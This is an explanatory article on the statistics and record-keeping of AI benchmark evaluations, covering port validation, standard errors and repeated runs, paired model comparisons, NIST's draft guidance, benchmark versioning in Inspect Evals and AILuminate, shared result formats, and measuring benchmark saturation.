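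Logs are especially important for difficult agent tasks, where a model may fail every item. If the reference score is also zero, the port's score matches it even if the port's tools are broken. Abbas and colleagues therefore require contributors to examine the logs by hand in such cases and look for easily fixed failures.

Scores that miss the 5% target are fairly common, often because settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, weren't published. According to the International Network, companies that host the same model may also set different limits on the length of its input, or round its internal numbers to save memory, which can make it less capable. If the provider has withdrawn the model used in the original paper, there may be no way to tell whether a mismatch comes from the port, the paper or the hosting company.

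If the prompt is adjusted until the scores match, the match is no longer good evidence that the port is right. For tuning a model's performance, the International Network recommends splitting the items into separate sets, with two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The same split would help when checking a port, although a benchmark with 500 questions would have only 100 to 150 left for the final score. The Network also suggests using the small exploratory set to check that results are broadly consistent with published ones, but five items, each worth 20 percentage points, would reveal only a gross failure.

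Even an exact match shows only that the port behaves like the original. A faithful port also reproduces any faulty scorer or wrong answer keys in the original.

### What a cheap check can miss

Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so contributors often check a port on a random subset, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the data. The result then depends partly on which questions end up in the subset. The *standard error* is the expected size of this kind of chance variation in a score. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly,

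standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If the reference score is 80% and the subset has 100 questions from a much larger benchmark, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. A perfect port would miss the reference score by more than 5 points about one time in five, and a port with a bug that lowers the score by 5 points would pass about half the time. (This assumes that "within 5%" means percentage points, which Abbas and colleagues don't specify.) So a pass or a narrow failure on a subset this small is weak evidence of whether the port is correct.

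A subset may also leave out the items that would expose a fault. Suppose the scorer mishandles an answer format that occurs in 1% of the questions. A random set of 100 questions will contain no such questions about 37% of the time. A full run might not reveal the fault either, because it changes the score by at most one percentage point, which is well within the tolerance. Someone has to notice the fault in the logs or write a unit test for that format.

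In a safety benchmark, rare items can matter most, such as a handful of requests about pathogens among thousands about fraud. Abbas and colleagues suggest that future checks could sample by difficulty or task type, which would guarantee that each kind of item appears at least once.

### How many repeats are enough

A model's answers vary from run to run even at temperature zero, partly because how a provider groups requests can affect the output. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but each repeat costs as much as the first run.

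To decide how many repeats are worth paying for, Abbas and colleagues run a model ten times on each of 100 random questions and calculate two quantities. The mean within-item variance, E[σᵢ²], measures how much the results for a single question vary from run to run. The variance of the item means, Var(x̄), measures how much the average score varies from question to question. By a rule they credit to Evan Miller of Anthropic, *K* repeats are enough when

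E[σᵢ²] ÷ *K* ≪ Var(x̄)

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". The rule works because the two quantities add up. For *n* questions, the standard error of the overall score is roughly

√((Var(x̄) + E[σᵢ²] ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*)

Repeats shrink only the second term.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of the easier half of the questions and a 30% chance on the harder half. The within-item variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easier questions and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the harder ones, so its mean is 0.15. The item means are 0.9 and 0.3, both 0.3 away from the overall average of 0.6, so their variance is 0.3² = 0.09. For a benchmark with 100 such questions, the standard error falls like this:

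| Runs per question (*K*) | E[σᵢ²] ÷ *K* | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 3.2 |
| unlimited | 0 | 3.0 |

Going from one run to five removes most of the noise that repeats can remove, and another five runs remove little more. To get below 3.0, the evaluator needs more questions. The rule doesn't define "much smaller", so someone still has to decide whether 0.03 against 0.09 is good enough.

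Repeated runs of a question don't count as new questions. If an evaluator treated 100 questions with ten runs each as 1,000 separate questions, the first formula would give a standard error of about 1.5 points, less than half the correct figure.

The rule also assumes that the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. But when someone checks a port on exactly the questions in the reference run, the questions are equally hard in both runs, so only the variation between runs matters. In the example, this variation contributes 3.9 points to the standard error with one run and 1.2 points with ten, so a person checking a port has good reason to run more repeats than the rule suggests.

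### Comparing two models

Readers of a leaderboard that shows only average scores can't tell which gaps between models are due to chance. Abbas and colleagues describe two ways to check this for a pair of models.

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 500 questions once. A gets 400 right (80%) and B gets 385 (77%). Both models are right on 370 questions and both are wrong on 85. Only A is right on 30, and only B is right on 15.

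The *unpaired* method treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. By the formula above, A's standard error is 1.79 points and B's is 1.88. The standard error of the difference is

√(1.79² + 1.88²) ≈ 2.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, giving 3 ± 5.1 points, or about −2 to 8. This range includes zero, so by this method B could be as good as A or better.

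The *paired* method compares the models question by question. Each question gets a difference *d*, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if they have the same result. The mean of *d* is (30 − 15) ÷ 500 = 0.03, the same 3 points as before. Its variance is the mean of *d*² minus the square of the mean:

45 ÷ 500 − 0.03² = 0.0891

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.30. Dividing it by √500 gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The 95% interval is 3 ± 2.6 points, or about 0.4 to 5.6, which excludes zero.

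Both methods use the same answers, but the unpaired one doesn't take into account that the same questions tend to be hard for both models. A harder set of questions would lower both scores by similar amounts, so question difficulty shouldn't add much to the uncertainty about the gap between them.

Pairing helps more when the models agree on more questions. If A alone had been right on 60 questions and B alone on 45, the scores would still be 80% and 77%, but the paired interval would widen to 3 ± 4.0 and include zero. Even the original interval comes fairly close to including zero. If A and B were equally likely to be right on each of the 45 questions where they differ, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would happen about 4% of the time.

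The paired method requires both models' results for each question, so a team that compares its own run with a published average has to use the wider, unpaired interval. The original researchers must have had the per-question results at some point.

Comparing many models can also produce false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if they were all equally good, about two pairs would be expected to show a "significant" difference at the 95% level. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of models (not exponentially, as Abbas and colleagues say), which is still fast enough to be a problem for a long leaderboard. A team that has a particular comparison in mind should therefore name it before looking at the scores.

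### What NIST's draft advises

NIST published AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, in January 2026 and took public comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network's July guidance, which builds on AI 800-2, still links to the first draft. Evaluators can use AI 800-2 as a checklist, but shouldn't describe it as a settled standard. On 24 November, NIST opened comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" presumably stands for superintelligence.

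The NIST AI 800-2 draft has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through its practices one by one. Before running a benchmark, evaluators should define their objective, which in a high-stakes assessment may be a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average. They should then design the procedure to allow comparison between models, resemble real use, keep costs reasonable and get good performance out of each model.

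These aims can conflict, because the best prompt varies from model to model. Abbas and colleagues chose uniformity and ran models without special prompting. The International Network recommends always scoring models the same way, but letting the prompts vary if the purpose is to find out what each model can do. That seems better for testing dangerous capabilities, since an attacker will look for the prompt that works.

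The draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty when reporting results, accounting for both the variation between a model's answers and the choice of questions. It notes that the analysis may leave out other sources, such as the format of the prompt. In the example of models A and B, a different prompt could change the 3-point gap by more than either interval suggests. The draft also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, so that other teams can make paired comparisons. It describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

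NIST's more technical companion, AI 800-3, is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It recommends generalised linear mixed models, which are statistical models that can estimate question difficulty and AI model ability together. NIST tried them on results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and reports that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. They take more statistical skill than the paired method, which needs only a spreadsheet, so they make most sense for teams that compare many AI models at once.

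The Princeton researchers mainly object that AI 800-2 treats the number of runs per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They think repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a single run can't measure how consistent a model is. They base this on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, with each task run five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which they measure by consistency and several other properties, improved only slightly.

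Their argument is strongest for agents that act without supervision. One agent might always solve the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of solving each one. Both average 70%, and their scores from a single run have the same standard error. But a company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, whereas the second might fail at any task. Miller's rule doesn't help distinguish them, because it concerns how precisely an evaluator knows the average. The first agent's within-item variance is zero, so one run is enough to estimate its average, but an evaluator would need a second run to see that the agent is consistent.

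## Recording versions so that scores stay comparable

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test, and a shared benchmark name doesn't guarantee that. LLaMA 65B, an open model from 2023, has scored both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) attributes the difference to the software that ran the test.

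Any part of a test can change while its name stays the same. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard separately in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology, so "the Terminal-Bench score" could refer to any of the three. Smaller changes are easier to miss. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), the firm corrected the answers to two questions in a test of long documents and updated the model that marks it. The test has only 25 questions, so the two corrections alone could move a score by up to 8 percentage points.

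Changes to the framework can also change a score, even when the benchmark stays the same. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), some of Inspect's standard prompting steps used to move text after any images in the prompt. Version 0.3.278, released on 9 October, keeps the original order, so evaluations with images may give different scores when rerun. Version 0.3.277, released three days earlier, fixed two scorers that gave any reply full marks if tidying up the correct answer (by removing punctuation, for instance) left it empty.

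### The N-X scheme

Every task in the Inspect Evals package has a version such as 3-D. Under the package's *Task Versioning* rules, contributors raise the number, called the *comparability version*, when a change could make new scores incomparable with old ones. They raise the letter when the way to call the task changes and a command written for one version might fail on another. New evaluations start at 1-A, neither part ever goes down, and a single update can raise both.

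The package as a whole has a separate number, which follows *semantic versioning*, a common software convention with three parts: major, minor and patch. It tells users whether an upgrade might break their code. If a task is at 3-D, the rules above and those in Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classify some sample changes like this:

| Change | New task version | Type of package update |
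|---|---|---|
| Fix a scorer that rejected correct answers | 4-D | patch |
| Rename the setting `max_toks` to `max_tokens` | 3-E | major |
| Add an optional `shuffle` setting, off by default | 3-E | minor |
| Lengthen the time limit and add a memory setting | 4-E | minor |
| Add an unrelated evaluation | 3-D | minor |
| Remove an unrelated evaluation | 3-D | major |

The package version number doesn't show whether scores are comparable. A scorer fix can be released as a patch, which people install routinely, even if new scores can no longer be compared with any earlier ones. Removing an evaluation counts as a major update, even though it doesn't affect scores on the remaining evaluations.

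N is a better guide, but it doesn't show how far scores moved, or whether they moved at all. N goes up for all tasks in the same evaluation together, so it can rise for a task that nobody changed. It can also stay the same when it should rise, because a contributor has to notice that a change might affect scores before raising it. Updates to Inspect itself, like the two in October, don't automatically raise N. The Inspect Evals Register can also list outside evaluations that don't follow the versioning guidelines, and the commit is a safer identifier for those.

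### Extra time on MLE-Bench

MLE-Bench tests machine-learning engineering with tasks from past competitions on the website Kaggle. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses it as a worked example. Version 3-A, from 19 February 2026, skips a whale-call competition that had become unavailable. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each sample (one attempt at one competition) to six minutes and let evaluators configure the processors and memory. The longer limit is a reason to raise N, and the new settings are a reason to raise X. Two runs of 4-B can still differ if one evaluator gives the model a faster machine.

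In the example, somebody tests GPT-4o on 3-A, upgrades the package and then tests GPT-5 on 4-B. GPT-5 scores higher, but it also had more time. The example then reruns each model on the other version. The scores, which are the share of attempts that produced a valid submission, are only illustrative:

| | 3-A | 4-B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

The original comparison, 90.9% against 95.5%, gives GPT-5 a lead of 4.6 points. With both models on 4-B the lead is 3.5 points, so the change of version accounts for the other 1.1. With both on 3-A the lead is 3.1 points, so the change of version accounts for 1.5. The two answers differ because the new version helps GPT-5 slightly more than GPT-4o. That could easily happen with real models, since extra minutes don't help a model that had already finished.

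All these differences are also well within the noise. The standard errors given for the first two scores are 6.1 and 4.4 points, so by the unpaired method the gap between them has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 4.6 points is about one extra success in 22. An evaluator who got these results couldn't tell whether GPT-5 was better, let alone how much of its lead came from the extra time.

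### Rerunning old models or freezing the test

When a new version of a benchmark produces scores that can't be compared with the old ones, an evaluator can rerun the old models on the new version or keep using the old version for new models. Rerunning costs more, because a team with 20 models on its leaderboard has to pay for 20 extra runs before it can add the next one. The team also can't rerun models that their providers have withdrawn, so it loses those from the leaderboard. The benefit is that all the scores come from the corrected test.

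Freezing the benchmark version requires only one run for each new model, but it preserves every fault in that version, and the results can't be compared with those of teams that upgraded. It also gets harder over time, because the old version may depend on data that has disappeared, as with the whale competition. An old copy of the framework may also be unable to call a new model. Inspect, for example, added support for Gemini 4 Argon on 14 October 2026. The evaluator can run the old benchmark on the newest framework, but then the test isn't completely frozen.

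Freezing the benchmark version makes sense for a team halfway through a series of tests if the update only changed something like the time limit. If the old scorer was marking correct answers wrong, rerunning the earlier tests is usually worth the money.

A cheaper compromise is to run some of the models on both versions and measure how much their scores shift. Artificial Analysis had results from both versions for its index, which compares *endpoints* (different providers' services for running the same model). Across 45 endpoints, the index moved by an average of 1.6 points, well inside its average confidence interval of ±4.3. But the index expresses each result as a percentage of the score from the firm's own copy of the model, which cancels out part of any change to the test. Artificial Analysis still warns against comparing raw scores on the long-document test across versions. A shift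 measured on a few models may also be wrong for the rest, as in the MLE-Bench example.

### AILuminate from draft to current release

Outsiders cannot fully use either remedy if part of the test is secret, as it is with AILuminate, a safety benchmark that measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable replies to hazardous requests. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, develops the benchmark.

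Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented a first draft of the benchmark in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. They published all the prompts but hid the names of the models they tested, and told readers not to use the draft to assess safety. They also required anyone publishing results to state the test version and to declare results from deprecated versions obsolete. Version 0.5.1 of the test software soon made Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the default scorer, according to MLCommons' *Releases*. The update also changed the prompt format for the previous scorer, which could affect results.

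The developers had found a number of problems in the draft that could give people a false sense of safety. As *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts, over 100 researchers and engineers then worked on solving them for v1.0. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the result, which differs from the draft in almost every part:

| | v0.5 draft | v1.0 |
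|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories tested | 7 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090, built from templates | 24,000, from three outside suppliers |
| Access to prompts | all public | half for practice, half secret |
| Judge | Llama Guard | a private group of models |
| Names of tested systems | hidden | published |

Scores from v0.5 therefore don't carry over to v1.0. Little was lost, since the draft's results were anonymous anyway.

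Grades may not stay comparable within v1.0 either. The score *S* is the percentage of a system's replies that break the benchmark's rules, and most grades depend on its ratio to the score of a reference:

*S*\* = *S*(system) ÷ *S*(reference)

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. It grades systems by the ratio of their score to this reference: 0.5 or less is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, at most 0.1% violating replies.

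Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 2% of its replies and the reference score is also 2%. The ratio is 1, so the chatbot is "Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the ratio becomes 2 and the same chatbot is only "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and want the standard to rise with it. That is reasonable for a buyer choosing among current products, but anyone tracking safety over several years needs the percentages as well as the grades. The judge tends to mark acceptable replies as violations, but it does this to the reference models too, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio.

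MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the secret set, and it doesn't disclose which models make up the judge. Outsiders therefore depend on MLCommons to announce changes to the secret set or the judge. MLCommons (2026) also describes a system that sends prompts the automatic judges can't handle to qualified human reviewers. This should make the marks more accurate, but it would also change the scorer.

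A team that runs the test itself has to check which version it used. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four: a demo with 1,200 prompts, two practice tests and the official test. The demo and one of the practice tests use open-source judges instead of the private judge. Only official results can be published, and a good score on the demo is weak evidence of how a system would do on the official test.

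AILuminate's version numbers since v1.0 are confusing. In a 2025 press release, MLCommons announced v1.1, which added French. English grades from v1.0 should still be valid, because adding a language doesn't by itself change the English test. (When Artificial Analysis went from v1.0 to v1.1, some raw scores did become incomparable.) But MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* labels the French results v1.0, while its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls the benchmark v1.1. In June 2026 MLCommons still listed the current safety release as v1.0, in English and French. Its Chinese results come from a v0.5 demo and are anonymous. Anyone who cites an AILuminate grade should give the language and date as well as the version.

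### What to record with a score

A version number is only one part of a full record. For a run of MLE-Bench, the record would need roughly the following:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Test | Task version, commit, which subset of the items, and a hash of their text |
| Prompt and scaffold | Full prompt, tools, time limit, processors and memory |
| Software | Versions of the benchmark package, the framework and the sandbox |
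| Model | Exact version, provider or local software, and any filters around the model |
| Generation settings | Temperature, maximum output length and reasoning effort |
| Scoring | What the score measures and whether higher is better; for tasks with a judge, its exact version and prompt |
| Uncertainty | Runs per item, the standard error and how the evaluator calculated it |
| Source | Who ran the test, when, and whether they developed the model |
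| Item results | The result for each item, with a transcript if it is safe to share |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. It changes if the text does, so it can reveal changes that version numbers miss. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the results with the official ones. On one benchmark, their run and the official one used different examples even though both followed the same HELM recipe, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows.

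The maximum output length can matter more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis tested GLM-5.3 on hard science questions, and the firm's own copy of the model answered 63.6% correctly. One provider's endpoint got only 7.6% because it limited every reply to 16,384 tokens (fragments of words), which often cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. A filter can also change a model's rating. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates Mistral Large 24.11 "Fair" in English by itself and "Good" with a filter on its output.

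Even the name of a measure can be ambiguous. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. If *L* is the model's total prediction error on the text and *N* is the text's length,

perplexity = e^(*L* ÷ *N*)

To compute perplexity, some programs divide the total error by the number of tokens and others by the number of words. Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for Llama-2-7B, with the same text and total error. A reader who saw both scores labelled only "perplexity" might conclude that they came from two models, one much better than the other.

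### Shared formats for results

Evaluators store these details in many different formats, which makes them hard to collect. Every Eval Ever, a project Batzner and colleagues describe, is meant to fix this. It launched in February 2026 and held over 200,000 results by 4 May. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a research group. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition, according to its *Introducing Evaluation Cards*.

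Each run gets its own record in a standard machine-readable format. Converters produce these records from the logs of Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness, another popular framework. The maintainers don't overwrite accepted records. They publish corrections and retractions separately, so a cited score doesn't silently change. The collection includes both of the conflicting LLaMA scores and records the software that produced each. Contributors can also send a score to the model's Hugging Face page with a link back to the full record, as the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains.

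The format has few required fields, because most existing results wouldn't qualify if it had more. This helps the collection grow, but most of its records lack the detail needed to repeat the run. About 98% of results don't include the platform that ran the model.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 results from the collection, grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. They checked whether each combination included the minimum settings needed for a rerun: the temperature and maximum output length, plus the framework, plan and limits for agent tasks. At least one of these was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. None of the agent results recorded the limits, even though a change of this kind made the MLE-Bench scores incomparable. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested the same model on the same benchmark,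 the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers filled in none. Some of the missing settings may be in papers or appendices that nobody has transcribed, so evaluators probably document more than these figures suggest.

Reuel and colleagues found only 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of these (52%), the scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold doesn't allow for chance, which can easily produce a gap that large on a benchmark with 100 questions. Other gaps may come from different prompts, output limits or versions of the test, but readers usually can't identify the cause unless the organisations report their settings.

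## Telling when a benchmark is saturated

In 2025 the five best models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so only five problems separated the first from the fifth. On LiveBench, whose maintainers regularly update its questions, the gap between first and fifth was almost the same, at 1.09 points, but the best score was only about 79%. Neither leaderboard helped readers much in choosing among the top models, but LiveBench still had room for higher scores, whereas MATH-500 had almost none.

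*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* if the top models can't be reliably told apart and their scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the models can't be told apart but the ceiling may be far off, the benchmark has *stagnated*. By these definitions, MATH-500 had saturated and LiveBench had probably only stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can become informative again without any change to the test, once someone builds a better kind of model. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides about the study give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

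Some researchers instead call a benchmark saturated when models match human performance. Akhtar and colleagues reject this definition, partly because human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently. Matching humans is also weak evidence of whether the test can still rank models. If people average 80% and the five best models score between 82% and 95%, the benchmark may still be very useful.

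### Plateaus before 2022

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied plateaus on a much larger scale in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They took results for 3,765 language and computer-vision benchmarks from Papers with Code, a site that disappeared three years later. For each measure with at least five record scores over at least a year, they traced how the record rose, then used a clustering program to sort the 1,079 curves by shape. The largest group, with 460 curves, mostly showed steady growth. Another 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed fairly flat before a sudden jump.

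Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 39% later rose sharply. That is a good reason not to retire a benchmark just because nobody has beaten the record for a while. The true share could be higher, since some of the 378 curves that stayed flat may have risen sharply after the data ended.

The shape of a flat curve also doesn't show why it is flat. Ott and colleagues give three possible causes: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or models have reached the ceiling. Missing data makes the cause even harder to identify, because they estimate that Papers with Code had only about a third of the papers with record results.

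They also didn't know the highest achievable score on each benchmark, because finding it would have required experts to check the benchmark for faults. They instead measured each curve against the best result so far, as Akhtar and colleagues also do.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard. They compare the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the gap that chance could produce.

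Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be the first and fifth scores, written as proportions, and *n* the number of items. The first step replaces *n* with a smaller "effective" size:

*n*(eff) = *n*^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and is normally 0.5

The standard error of the gap is then

SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) ÷ *n*(eff))

This is the unpaired formula for comparing two models, except for the effective size. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

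*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ SE

and the saturation index is

*S* = e^(−*R*²)

If the five models are tied, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, *S* falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues divide the scale into five bins, shown here with the values of *R* that correspond to them:

| Saturation | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
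| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a benchmark with 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 92%. The two variance terms are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736, which add up to 0.1211. With α at 0.5, the effective size is √1,000, or about 31.6, so the standard error is √(0.1211 ÷ 31.6), or 6.2 percentage points. *R* is the 3-point gap divided by 6.2, or 0.48, and *S* is e^(−0.235), or 0.79, which means the benchmark is highly saturated.

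That result depends almost entirely on α:

| α | Effective size | Standard error (points) | *R* | *S* | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.8 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 32 | 6.2 | 0.48 | 0.79 | High |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.73 | 0.0006 | Very low |

An α of 1 gives the ordinary standard error. The 3-point gap is then statistically significant, so the benchmark still separates the first model from the fifth. An α of 0 treats every benchmark as if it had a single question.

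Akhtar and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the true sizes would give the huge benchmarks tiny standard errors and "artificially low" saturation. But the low saturation may not be artificial, since a huge benchmark can detect smaller differences. A better argument for some discount is that more items don't reduce other sources of error, such as a prompt that suits one model better than another. Raising *n* to a power is still a strange way to allow for that, because it treats a benchmark of 100 items as if it had 10 and one of 100,000 items as if it had 316.

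The authors tested how much these choices matter. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed much the same (Spearman correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin. With α at 0, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% stayed in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% stayed in the same bin. The authors report that most changes were between neighbouring bins, though the worked example moves three bins, from high to very low.

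The paper gives enough detail on five benchmarks to repeat the calculation with α at 1:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | *S*, α = 0.5 | *S*, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | almost 0 (very low) |
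| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | almost 0 (very low) |

The index is a reasonable way to decide which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but the label "high" or "low" means little by itself.

Switching to α = 1 wouldn't by itself fix the labels. Five equally good models rarely get identical scores, because chance affects each score differently. If their errors were independent, the gap between the best and worst scores would average about 1.6 standard errors, which corresponds to an *S* of about 0.07. The index would then rate saturation as "low" for a benchmark that couldn't distinguish the models at all. In practice the gap is smaller, because models tend to fail the same questions. MATH-500, for example, falls in the low bin with α at 1, but its *R* is 1.4, below the 1.96 required for a significant difference.

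The default has the opposite problem. Akhtar and colleagues also use 1.96 as the threshold for calling models statistically alike. They say Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, has strong discriminative power, but its *R* is only 1.23 at the default setting, so an 11-point gap on 2,500 questions would count as noise under their threshold. The paired method is better than the index for checking whether a benchmark can separate two particular models.

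### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues collected 61 evaluation reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks in them. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards. They then added some from highly cited papers and others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60 benchmarks, and a second person reviewed each entry.

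At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high bin. The rate was 42.9% for benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% for those more than 60 months old. The groups are so small that this difference amounts to only a few benchmarks, and the trend isn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the relationship was no longer significant after adjusting for age.

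The other comparisons came out like this:

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Languages | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Wording | 14 built from templates, 46 not | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |
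| Authorship | Experts, crowd workers, programs or a mixture | Expert-written ones less saturated at similar ages |
| Known faults, such as leaks or wrong answers | 40 with, 20 without | Those with faults more saturated, but 21 months older on average |
| Size | A few dozen items to several hundred thousand | Larger ones less saturated |

The paper also fits a statistical model to many of these properties at once. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, while private test sets, answer format and templates had no reliable ones. The model accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but a close fit is fairly easy to get with only 60 benchmarks and so many properties and interactions to choose from. The fit doesn't show that the model would predict saturation in other benchmarks.

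### How well the conclusions hold up

Akhtar and Reuel's slides list the protective effect of private test sets among the "myths" about saturation, but their study included only four private benchmarks, far too few to show that. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the difference in rates wouldn't have been statistically significant, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The study is compatible with private test sets having no effect or a large one. It does give a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, since a private benchmark can saturate just because models get better at the task.

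The findings on answer format and language are somewhat more convincing because they are based on larger groups. Still, with only a few dozen benchmarks, "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The evidence for expert-written questions comes mostly from comparing benchmarks of similar ages, with ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that lasted. Experts may write harder questions, in which case the difficulty is probably what helps, and it might not matter who writes them.

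The finding about test size partly follows from the formula. With the same scores as before, 95% and 92%, and α at 0.5, a benchmark with 100 items gets an *S* of 0.93, one with 10,000 gets 0.48, and one with 100,000 gets 0.10. Size and saturation would therefore be correlated even if large benchmarks spread models' scores no further apart than small ones do. Controlling for other properties doesn't remove this effect, because test size is still part of the number that the statistical model predicts. Using more items is still sound advice, but the study is only weak evidence that large benchmarks stay useful for longer.

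More fundamentally, the index doesn't measure how close models are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, and the best model reaches that score by definition. The second half of their definition therefore has no effect, and any tight cluster of scores gets a high *S*. As a result, LiveBench, at 79%, has a higher value than MATH-500, at 99%.

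For the same gap between scores, the formula gives higher values further from the ceiling, because chance variation is largest for scores near 50%. With 1,000 items and α at 0.5, scores of 95% and 92% give an *S* of 0.79, while scores of 51% and 48% give 0.94. The paper acknowledges that a high value can mean stagnation, so its headline figure of 29 benchmarks mixes those near their ceiling with those where progress has stalled.

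Considering the top score alongside *S* helps to separate them. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, used the same framework to plot the two against each other for four types of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Among the writing benchmarks, all but one were highly saturated, and most had top scores well below the maximum. Two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, were also highly saturated with top scores well below the maximum.

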